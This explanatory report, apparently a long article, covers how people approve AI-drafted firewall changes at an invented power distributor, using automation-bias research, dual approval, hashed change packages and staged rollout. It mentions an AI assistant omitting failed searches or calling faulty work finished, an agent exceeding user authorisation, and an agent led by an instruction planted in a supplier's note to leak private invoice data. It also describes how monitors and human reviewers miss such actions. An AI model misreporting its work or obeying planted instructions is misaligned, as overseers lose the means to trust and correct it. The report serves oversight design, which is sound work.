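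At the distributor, network engineers write the policy rules and keep them where the assistant's account cannot edit them. The change system collects a fresh configuration from the firewall through its own account and puts the checking tools' output straight into the record for approval. The assistant receives a copy of the output so it can revise its draft, and each revision goes through all the checks again.

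Asking a second language model to review the draft is a less independent check than running a program that subtracts one set of pairs from another, because the program doesn't use the description of the purpose. The review takes little effort and may catch an oddity, but if the second model works from the same description and lacks the same documents, it can easily make the same mistake.

Even an independent check tests only the properties someone specified, so "passed" should always appear with the name of the property and the timestamp of the data.

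### The change package

The approver needs all this in one place. Bilal and colleagues say people should review a structured bundle that staff can archive and replay, instead of a chat transcript. Their bundle contains the proposed change, the conditions it assumes, the completed checks, a plan for applying it in stages, the rollback and pointers to the evidence. The distributor's change package adds the purpose of the change, the alternatives the assistant rejected and a list of what nobody checked.

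This is the fictional package for the wide rule. The last column shows the source of each part, because approvers should treat an assistant's explanation differently from a device's log.

| Part | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | Add to the substation firewall: allow from 10.20.0.0/16 to substations 1–40 | Change system, from the draft |
| Purpose | Restore readings from substations 4, 9, 17, 22, 31 and 38 | Assistant |
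| Raw readings | 19:10 firewall clean-up takes effect; 19:38 last readings from the six; 19:40 alarm; 19:44 firewall refuses requests from 10.20.1.10 and 10.20.1.11 to all six | Change system, from device logs |
| Alternatives rejected | Stalled program: requests are reaching the firewall. Failed link: the firewall itself refuses the requests. Narrower rule: no record that the assistant considered one | Assistant; change system for the last entry |
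| Check results | Syntax: pass. Policy: pass. Reachability, on data from 19:52: fault reproduced; 12 of 12 needed connections restored; 2,621,360 excess pairs. Twin: readings return | Change system |
| Not checked | Test rig. Real substation controllers (the twin uses stand-ins). Why engineers deleted the old rule: search found no document. Why readings continued for 28 minutes after the clean-up | Change system; an engineer for the last entry |
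| Rollback | Delete the added rule, then confirm that the firewall again allows 68 pairs | Assistant; change system tested it on the twin |

The change system does not automatically reject the draft over the excess pairs, because one evening's log may miss connections that the distributor needs. The two approvers decide whether to reject it, and they can ask what the other 2,621,360 pairs are for, since the package does not explain them.

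Raw readings need timestamps because an accurate observation can be too old to use. Listing the rejected alternatives lets approvers check them, for instance by confirming in the traffic log that requests are reaching the firewall. The 28-minute delay probably means that the firewall kept existing connections open until they closed on their own, as many firewalls do. But nobody has confirmed this, so it belongs on the list of open questions.

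Bilal and colleagues suggest including gaps in testing in a risk score:

Risk = α × potential impact + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Coverage means how thoroughly the checks exercise the changed lines. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Including coverage is sensible because a site can have hundreds of tests and none that exercise the new line. Adding the terms has the same weakness as the average that the distributor rejected for its approval table, since a familiar kind of change could score well despite poor testing. The distributor lists the gaps separately and leaves them out of the score.

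### Obstacles the assistant leaves out

The assistant should not be the only source for the list of gaps, because it may miss problems or fail to report them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one small model submitted a faulty configuration as finished in more than a third of its runs.

An operator can instruct its assistant to report every obstacle, but approvers cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it has left something out.

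In the invented case, the assistant searched for why engineers had deleted the old rule and found nothing, because nobody had loaded the project plan. If its explanation left out the failed search, "restore the deleted rule" would look like a complete answer, and the approvers would not know that the engineers might have had a good reason for deleting it.

The surrounding software can record such gaps because every search and device query passes through it. When a query fails, times out or comes back empty, the software can copy that event into the package without relying on the assistant. It should also keep a list of the evidence that each type of change requires, because a log of failed searches omits any that the assistant never tried. A required item with no matching entry shows where a search is missing.

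A site can test its assistant by removing a document needed to fix a practice fault and checking whether the assistant's explanation mentions that the document is missing. Staff should repeat the test with every new model, because a model that drafts better fixes may be worse at reporting what it could not find.

### Tying approval to the exact change

An approval should apply only to the change that the approver saw. Otherwise, a well-meaning colleague could widen a rule after someone approved it, and the change system could load the wider rule while the log still showed a valid approval.

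The distributor prevents this with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that staff use to check software updates. When the package is ready, the change system freezes it and computes its hash, and each approver signs that hash. Before loading the rule, the change system computes the hash again and stops if the hashes differ. If the second approver asks for an edit, the first approval lapses, because otherwise the two people would be approving different rules.

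The distributor has to include the device, the rule's position and the version of the configuration being changed in the hash, along with the added line. Firewalls usually apply the first rule that matches, so the same line can open a connection if it comes above a blocking rule and have no effect if it comes below one. It would also have a different effect on another firewall. The approval screen displays the rule from the same frozen file, because a signature on the full text is of little use if the screen cut off half the addresses.

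Approvals also need to expire, because the reasons for a change go out of date even when its text stays the same. The change system loads the distributor's rule only if all three of these conditions hold:

```
hash of package now      =  hash the approvers signed
hash of live state now   =  hash recorded during the checks
time now                 <  time of approval + 60 minutes
```

The second condition cancels the approval if the network has changed since the checks. "Live state" covers the firewall's configuration and the facts the draft relies on, such as the addresses of the two servers and six substations. If a server gets a new address while the rule is waiting, the hash changes and the rule goes back for new checks. The change system locks the firewall's configuration before this last comparison so that nobody can alter it between the comparison and the loading.

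The distributor includes in the hash only devices and facts that could affect the rule. A hash of the entire network would change every few minutes, and approvals would lapse so often that staff would look for a way round the system. Some devices also write the current time into every configuration export, which changes the hash even when nothing important has changed, so the distributor removes those lines before hashing.

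### Approval designed around consequences

A complete package can still be hard to use if the important fact is in the fifth row of a table. In November 2026, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested an approval screen that shows the combined effect of an action first (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*).

An action can look harmless when reviewed on its own. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private. The full log does show this, but the reviewer has to connect several entries to notice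 it.

The screen they designed quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action the system will carry out. Just above the approve and deny buttons, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. Reviewers can open the log entries that support this statement. The screen leaves them to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

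Separate monitoring software supplies these facts. It records each action and tracks which files were derived from which others, without relying on the agent's own account. When a record is incomplete, the software reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each version of the screen. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restriction:

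| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Rearranging it seems to have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

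The monitoring software had a larger effect when it could block actions by itself. In full runs with two small AI agents, blocking cut the number of runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. When records were incomplete, its detection rate for violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%, so it may miss more of these violations at sites where older equipment keeps poor logs.

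The participants were not control-room engineers, and they saw far more bad requests than an engineer would. Still, the design is easy to copy. The distributor could put this above its approve button: "This rule would let any of 65,536 addresses contact all 40 substations. Fixing the fault requires 2 addresses and 6 substations." The same approach would help if someone had split a rule into 40 smaller ones, as long as the change system added up their effects and showed the total at each approval.

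Approvers may come to rely on the one-sentence summary. If the change system computed it from an old configuration, it might wrongly read "This rule gives no new access". People often accept a clear explanation more readily than they should. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show reviewers deliberately wrong summaries and measure how many reviewers notice the errors.

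## Why operators accept wrong proposals and what helps

The package for the invented distributor's firewall rule includes clear evidence against the rule, a count of 2,621,360 excess pairs of sender and substation, but the two competent engineers who review it both approve the rule. The first engineer sees that the assistant found the right cause and that the readings return on the digital twin. She thinks the large number describes the maintenance range, which had access to the substations for years. The second engineer sees her signature, confirms that the readings return and signs too.

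Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake in simulated cockpits and control rooms since the 1990s, and more recently among people who review AI systems' work. The share of people who accept a wrong proposal ranges from under 5% to over 85%, depending on the task, their training and how many proposals they have already seen.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads people to make *errors of commission*, in which they follow wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not point it out. *Complacency* means monitoring or checking the automation too little because it usually works. Complacency causes many errors of both kinds, but people can also look at all the relevant evidence and still follow wrong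 advice.

Approving the wide rule is an error of commission, because the engineers followed a wrong recommendation. It also resembles an error of omission, because the assistant's explanation never mentioned the extra access and the engineers did not look for it. The difference matters because some training reduces only one kind of error. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" hides several causes, and that the usual responses, new training or procedures, do not address them all.

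### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator in which they tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

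Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on six other occasions it recommended something that the instruments contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

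The aid improved performance overall because the improvement on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the harm on the other 12. An operator who looked only at average performance would have kept the aid and might never have noticed the new errors.

The students followed the aid even though they believed it was fallible. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, below its actual 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, but this correlation can't show which came first.

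Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights, nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

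### Experiments in simulated control rooms

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task closer to approving a network fix. In it, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to identify the fault and send the right repair order. They could check any diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, usually two to four.

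One group of students worked without an aid. Each of the other three groups had a different aid. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The experimenters warned everyone with an aid to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

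The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids (43%, 50% and 36%). With only 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the results give no reason to think that having to carry out a repair makes people judge the diagnosis more carefully. Keeping an assistant from applying its own changes gives operators time to check them, but they still have to check them well.

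Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

To find out what had happened, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six had skipped a necessary check. The other five had looked at everything, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed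 it anyway.

This "looking-but-not-seeing" effect limits what an approval log can prove. The distributor's change system could record that both engineers opened the reachability results and kept them on screen for a minute, but not whether they took in the number. The first engineer might sincerely remember it as normal.

Error rates differ a lot even between studies that used this same simulation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, an earlier study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 74% of 23 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it fully. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed a wrong diagnosis. An operator therefore can't apply a miss rate from the literature to its own control room.

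### Studies of AI advice and AI agents

The largest recent test involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, about 17% when they came early in a session and about 5% when they came after 50 or more other requests.

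Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in the result, since it also reports that customers get more work done with the automatic check. The testers were in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Even so, they caught fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands, which is a poor result for human review.

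The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that presentation matters too, but the screens that led to fewer unsafe approvals also took more effort to use. On a standard 100-point workload questionnaire, the short description scored 27 and the two screens with the full history scored 43 and 44.

Other studies found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In a control room, rejecting a correct fix leaves the fault in place.

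Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the other studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence of it.

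Expertise does not fully protect against this bias, as the pilots and their engines show. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 skin-disease questions with the help of a language model. The researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have.

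### How far this evidence applies to network assistants

None of these experiments involved engineers approving changes to an isolated control network. Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 works and found 28 that directly evaluate language models for network or IT operations, none of which is mainly a long-term study of how people work with such a system. They say evidence from other fields can suggest a hypothesis or a design requirement, but cannot show that a network assistant meets that requirement. By this standard, the cockpit experiments give the distributor a good reason to test its approvers but do not predict how they will score.

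The power industry has produced little evidence of its own. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a tool that recommends how to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. They measured trust, workload and heart rate, but only in a pilot with one participant, because they aimed to demonstrate the method.

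The distributor's engineers could do better or worse than the people in these studies. They know their network and would face the consequences of a mistake, which should make them more careful. But they may also see months of good proposals before a bad one, while laboratory participants see at most a few hours' worth. Their assistant also writes fluent explanations, whereas the cockpit aid showed only short prompts.

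Those explanations may sound more certain than the evidence allows. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading language models business data in which two things were correlated but neither clearly caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92–100% of responses when the question was framed as academic, but in only 7–18% when it asked for practical advice, as an engineer does when asking for a fix during a fault.

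### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. The company takes the newer figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't prove it, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

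An invented month at the distributor shows how little the rate reveals. Suppose the assistant makes 200 proposals and 10 of them are harmful. Automatic checks stop 7 of the harmful ones and let all 190 good ones through, so the operator sees 193 proposals, of which 3 are harmful. If the operator never refuses a good proposal, the approval rates are as follows:

| Operator | Harmful proposals accepted | Approval rate |
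|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful proposal | 0 | 190 ÷ 193 = 98.4% |
| Misses half of them | 1.5 | 191.5 ÷ 193 = 99.2% |
| Approves everything | 3 | 193 ÷ 193 = 100% |

A perfect reviewer and one who never reads anything differ by 1.6 percentage points, which chance could easily hide over a month or two. Someone can tell the two apart only by knowing which proposals were harmful, as Anthropic did when it planted the dangerous commands.

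Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the *plans* that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests the same people review more actively when a request is about something they have an opinion on. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste or cost, however, so the figure does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

Low error rates can mislead in the same way. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI aid in which accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. This is a good result for the aid, but the figure covers all observations, including the many in which the advice was right. The operator who misses half of the harmful proposals also wrongly accepts a proposal in only 0.8% of cases (1.5 ÷ 193).

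### What a second approver adds

If a second approver also misses half of the harmful proposals, and the two people's mistakes are independent, the expected number of wrong acceptances falls from 1.5 a month to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But two people who read the same package are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they see the same description of the purpose, the same successful test on the twin and the same large number in the fifth row. Whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second, who may also check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has signed.

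The nuclear industry has a standard way of allowing for this. Its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how often people make mistakes in a procedure, and adjusts the estimate when one person's mistake makes another's more likely. It starts with N, the probability that the second person would make the mistake if the first person's work had no influence. Under what THERP calls "high dependence", the probability that the second person misses something the first person missed is

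(1 + N) ÷ 2

This is halfway between N and 1. When N is 0.5, it is 0.75, so the distributor should expect 3 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 1.13 wrong acceptances a month. The second approver prevents a quarter of the first approver's mistakes instead of half.

The table repeats the calculation for better and worse approvers. The last row uses roughly the miss rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Each person's miss rate (N) | One approver | Two, independent | Two, high dependence |
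|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 86% | 2.58 | 2.22 | 2.40 |

Under high dependence, a second approver prevents at most half of the first one's mistakes, however skilled both are. Independence therefore matters most when the approvers are good. If each misses 10% of harmful proposals, two independent approvers let through about one every three years, while two highly dependent approvers let through about two a year.

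Even assuming high dependence may be optimistic for people who work side by side. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew the simulator alone and 48 pairs flew it together. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but the pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students who worked alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, so they were not full-time checkers, but many second approvers also have other work.

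People can also make the same mistakes as the automatic checks. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. Some commands were presumably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. In the invented month, the operator is assumed to catch half of what the checks miss. This result suggests that the real proportion could be lower than the operator's overall catch rate.

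A second approver also refuses some good proposals. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of the 190 good proposals a month, a single approver blocks 19, while two independent approvers who must both agree block about 36. The 10% figure is plausible, since participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests. These extra refusals are another reason to require two people only for changes that could do serious harm.

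The distributor can make its second review more independent with little extra work. The second engineer could start from the raw readings without seeing the first engineer's decision or the assistant's explanation. Better still, the second engineer could be someone with different knowledge, such as one of the engineers who did the clean-up and knew why they deleted the old rule.

### Which countermeasures work

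Training with faulty advice has good experimental support. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the aid give half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. The students who had seen it fail regained their trust in it after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check it more thoroughly than the other group. The session lasted at most a couple of hours, so it is unclear whether the effect would survive months of good advice.

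The training has to include the kind of failure engineers need to catch. Bahner and colleagues exposed some students to faults that the aid failed to announce. At the first missed alarm in the later test, 18% of those students overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. But the two groups were about equally likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Practice with missed alarms or wrong diagnoses may therefore not prepare the distributor's engineers for a proposal that identifies the right cause but changes too much. They need to practise on proposals that restore the readings but also open access nobody needs.

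Warnings work less well than experience. Skitka found that students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59 of 6 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they *must* verify each recommendation made no significant difference, and neither did showing "Verify" next to it. Some training reduced automation bias considerably in the experiments, but nothing eliminated it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is true only in the sense that they did not eliminate it.

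Having operators form their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's is also promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a theoretical reason from safety engineering, which is that engineers who start from an AI's analysis tend to spend their time verifying what it found and look less for what it left out. Siddique puts verification at 60 to 70% of their effort, but this is a modelling assumption, not a measurement.

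Whether the AI gives its opinion first or second may matter less for average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in both orders. But a method can help people resist wrong advice without changing their average accuracy.

At the distributor, a diagnosis alone would not have been enough, because an engineer working independently might well have concluded that the clean-up deleted a necessary rule and agreed with the assistant that it should come back. Before opening the package, the engineer also needs to write down what the fix should allow, in this case "two servers to six substations". That takes a minute or two and makes a rule for 65,536 addresses and 40 substations look wrong immediately. During a fault, this is probably worth doing for any change that needs two approvers, but not for restarting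 a data collector.

Asking for approval less often should also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and contrasts a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. Claude Code's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, which fits this view. However, each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been working faster from the start.

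People who get too many requests may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request contained no explanation of what the command would do to the files.

In the invented month, suppose 140 of the 190 good proposals are routine and can go ahead with only a log entry. The operator then sees 53 proposals instead of 193, and the share that is harmful rises from 1.6% to 5.7%. The operator has more time for each one and more reason to expect a problem. This only works if the approval table sends all three harmful proposals to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends scheduling reviews for when people are alert, and giving breaks and rotation to reviewers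 whose judgment is slipping. A fault in the evening leaves little choice about when to review, but a second approver who has just come on shift may be better than one who is about to leave.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In an experiment described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The effort of correcting an AI matters even without an explanation. In an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

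The distributor should therefore judge an explanation by how quickly it lets an engineer find a mistake. "The clean-up removed a rule these substations depended on" is true and persuasive, but an engineer can't check the proposed rule against it as they could against a list of the 12 blocked connections. Refusing a proposal should also take no more effort than approving it. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification and a phone call, tired engineers will tend to approve.

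The surrounding software can also prompt the assistant to reconsider its draft before an engineer sees it. When Okumura prompted the models to re-examine their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", in 71–100% of cases their responses acknowledged that the evidence was weak. This step is easy to automate, but it addresses overconfidence about the cause and would not have narrowed the distributor's rule.

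Time limits have the weakest evidence. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an aid carried out its repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Participants using this aid spent more time checking the diagnosis than those who had to carry out the repair themselves, but the two groups were under different time pressure, so the result is hard to interpret. A fixed veto period would also be unsuitable for a control network, because the change would go ahead if nobody was paying attention.

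A minimum reading time of 60 seconds would not necessarily make anyone notice more, and people could spend the minute on another screen. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis did spend longer on each reading, but probably because they had noticed something. The distributor's 60-minute limit on approvals does not hurry the approver, because it starts only when the person approves.

### Protection or blame

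Some critics think human approval does little to protect a system and mostly determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong. Their case is strong where reviewers catch few mistakes. If the distributor's operator were no better than Anthropic's testers, about 2.6 of the 3 harmful proposals would go live each month, each approved by a named engineer. The vendor could then blame the customer for approving the change, and managers could blame the engineer, who had a few minutes to decide, relied on evidence the assistant had partly selected, and was under pressure to restore the readings.

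The prospect of blame does not reliably make people more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline-type pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator and found no significant effect. Data from real sessions also seem to cast doubt on manual approval. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

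Defenders of approval can reply that an engineer with a full change package is much better placed to judge a proposal than a tester clicking through commands. In the article that reports the 13.6% catch rate, Anthropic still recommends that people review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves. In its earlier article, Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic check missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised, and says the check could be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

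Approvers may also know things that no automatic check can look up. The distributor's software could count the excess connections, but nobody had loaded the project plan, so only a person could say that the engineers had deleted the old rule on purpose. And since the change system loads nothing without an approval, a malfunctioning or hijacked assistant can't change the firewall by itself.

Critics answer that these are reasons to ask a particular person who has the relevant knowledge, rather than to collect a signature from whoever is on shift. At the distributor, two people signed, and neither knew about the project plan. A site that uses approvals as a substitute for better automatic checks may even become less safe, because everyone assumes that somebody else has caught the problem.

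Both sides are right about different approval steps. An approver who has the evidence, time and authority to refuse can stop a harmful change, and for a change that exposes 40 substations, even a moderate chance of that is worth a delay of several minutes. When the approver lacks any of the three, the signature mainly shifts blame. It is easy to check whether engineers have the authority on paper, but harder to tell whether they feel able to use it while control-room staff are waiting. The pilots who *felt* accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had told them they were accountable. An engineer who can refuse a draft without defending the delay has more reason to feel accountable than one whose signature is a formality.

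## Applying an approved change and undoing it

Once both signatures are on the package, the invented distributor's change system can load the wide firewall rule. How staff load it affects how many substations a mistake can reach and how quickly they can reverse it. Bilal and colleagues argue that the real challenge is deploying a new configuration without causing disruption, and that finding one is only part of the problem. The checks that they say an assistant must not be able to bypass include a *canary* rollout, in which staff first apply a change to a small part of the network, and rules for when to roll it back.

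A cautious procedure has six steps:

1. Confirm that the live network still matches the state the approvers saw.
2. Save the old configuration.
3. Secure a way into the device that does not depend on the change.
4. Apply the change to one site.
5. Watch that site for a period fixed in advance.
6. Widen the change in stages, watching after each one.

The distributor's change system already compares hashes just before it loads a rule. But when it applies a rule in stages, loading the rule for one substation changes the firewall's configuration, so a check against the original state would block the next stage. The system therefore works out the expected configuration after each stage in advance, and the approvers sign the whole sequence.

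### A saved copy and a second way in

Staff should keep a copy of the old configuration somewhere other than the device, and load it onto a spare device at least once. Some exports leave out passwords and keys, and a test load can show this before an outage. It also helps to record how the network behaved before the change, such as which readings arrived and how often, so that staff can compare the new behaviour with it.

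Restoring the whole file also erases anything colleagues have changed since it was saved. To undo a one-line rule, it is safer to delete the line and keep the full copy for a device that has become unusable. Many devices have a separate start-up configuration that they load after a power cut. If staff update only the running configuration, the fix disappears at the next restart, perhaps months later.

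Rogers' engineers lost remote access to their routers in 2022 because their management network ran over the core that had failed. Companies with connected networks often guard against this by attaching a mobile modem to the device, but on an isolated network the modem would break the air gap. The operator can instead build a private link used only for management, or have a technician on site connect a laptop to the device by cable. The distributor uses a technician because its firewall is in its control centre. Before the change, she logs in to make sure the connection works. She uses an account stored on the firewall itself, since a bad rule could cut off the server that checks passwords.

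### Choosing the first site and the wait

A good first site is one that staff can reach quickly, where a failure would do little harm and the equipment is typical. These aims can conflict, because the least important substation may also have the oldest controller. For a repair, the site should also have the fault being repaired, because a trial without it can show only that the change did no damage.

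The distributor chooses substation 9 from the six silent ones. It is close to a depot, supplies no hospital and has the same controller as four of the other five. The fifth has an older controller, so staff watch it most closely in the next stage.

How long staff should wait after a change depends on what could delay signs of a fault. Readings continued for 28 minutes after the firewall clean-up, so anyone watching for only ten minutes would have seen nothing wrong. If open connections caused that delay, staff can avoid it by closing them as soon as they load a change, so every machine must reconnect under the new rules.

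Intermittent faults take longer to appear. If a change caused one reading in 100 to fail, staff would need to watch about 300 readings to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At one reading every ten seconds, that takes 50 minutes. A problem in a program that runs only at night would not show up until the next morning.

Waiting also prolongs the time that sites already out of view stay that way. An early attempt can do little further harm at the five other silent substations, so the distributor moves on to them after ten minutes. It waits another half hour before changing any working substation. Monitoring after the rollout has to catch effects that take longer to appear.

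### How a confirmed commit works

An engineer who misconfigures a firewall remotely can block the connection needed to fix it. NETCONF has an optional feature for this situation, the *confirmed commit*. The name is confusing because the change is still waiting for confirmation. A correction proposed on an IETF mailing list uses the term "to be confirmed" commit to distinguish it from the later commit that confirms it.

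1. The change system puts the new rule in the firewall's candidate configuration and sends a commit marked as confirmed.
2. The firewall makes the rule live immediately and starts a timer. The timer runs for 600 seconds unless the change system asks for a different period.
3. Staff test the network while the timer runs.
4. If they are satisfied, the change system sends a second, ordinary commit, and the rule stays.
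5. If no second commit arrives in time, the firewall restores the previous configuration by itself.

The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) quotes the passage of the NETCONF standard, RFC 6241, that makes the last step compulsory for devices that offer the feature. An engineer who has lost access cannot tell the device to undo the change, so the device has to undo it if no confirmation arrives. The device must also restore the old configuration if it reboots before the timer expires, and normally if the connection that sent the first commit closes. The change system can instruct the device to keep waiting after the connection closes, which is useful when the test involves disconnecting.

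Staff who see a problem can cancel the commit without waiting for the timer. After the second commit succeeds, the device no longer reverts automatically, and any later rollback is a new change.

The distributor keeps the shared candidate locked until the second, confirming commit, so that this commit cannot include a colleague's edits. Only the change system can send it, because otherwise an assistant could make a temporary change permanent.

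### What the timer does for each rule

In the invented case, the engineers sign at 20:05. At 20:10 the change system applies the rule to substation 9 only, letting the whole maintenance range contact it. The readings return within a minute, the technician can still log in, and the engineer on shift confirms the change in the change system. The same thing happens with the other five substations at 20:20.

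The table compares the wide rule with the sufficient one, and with a mistake that the timer is designed for.

| After loading | Sufficient rule | Wide rule | Rule that locks out the change system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change system can connect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Readings return | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Second commit arrives | Yes | Yes | No |
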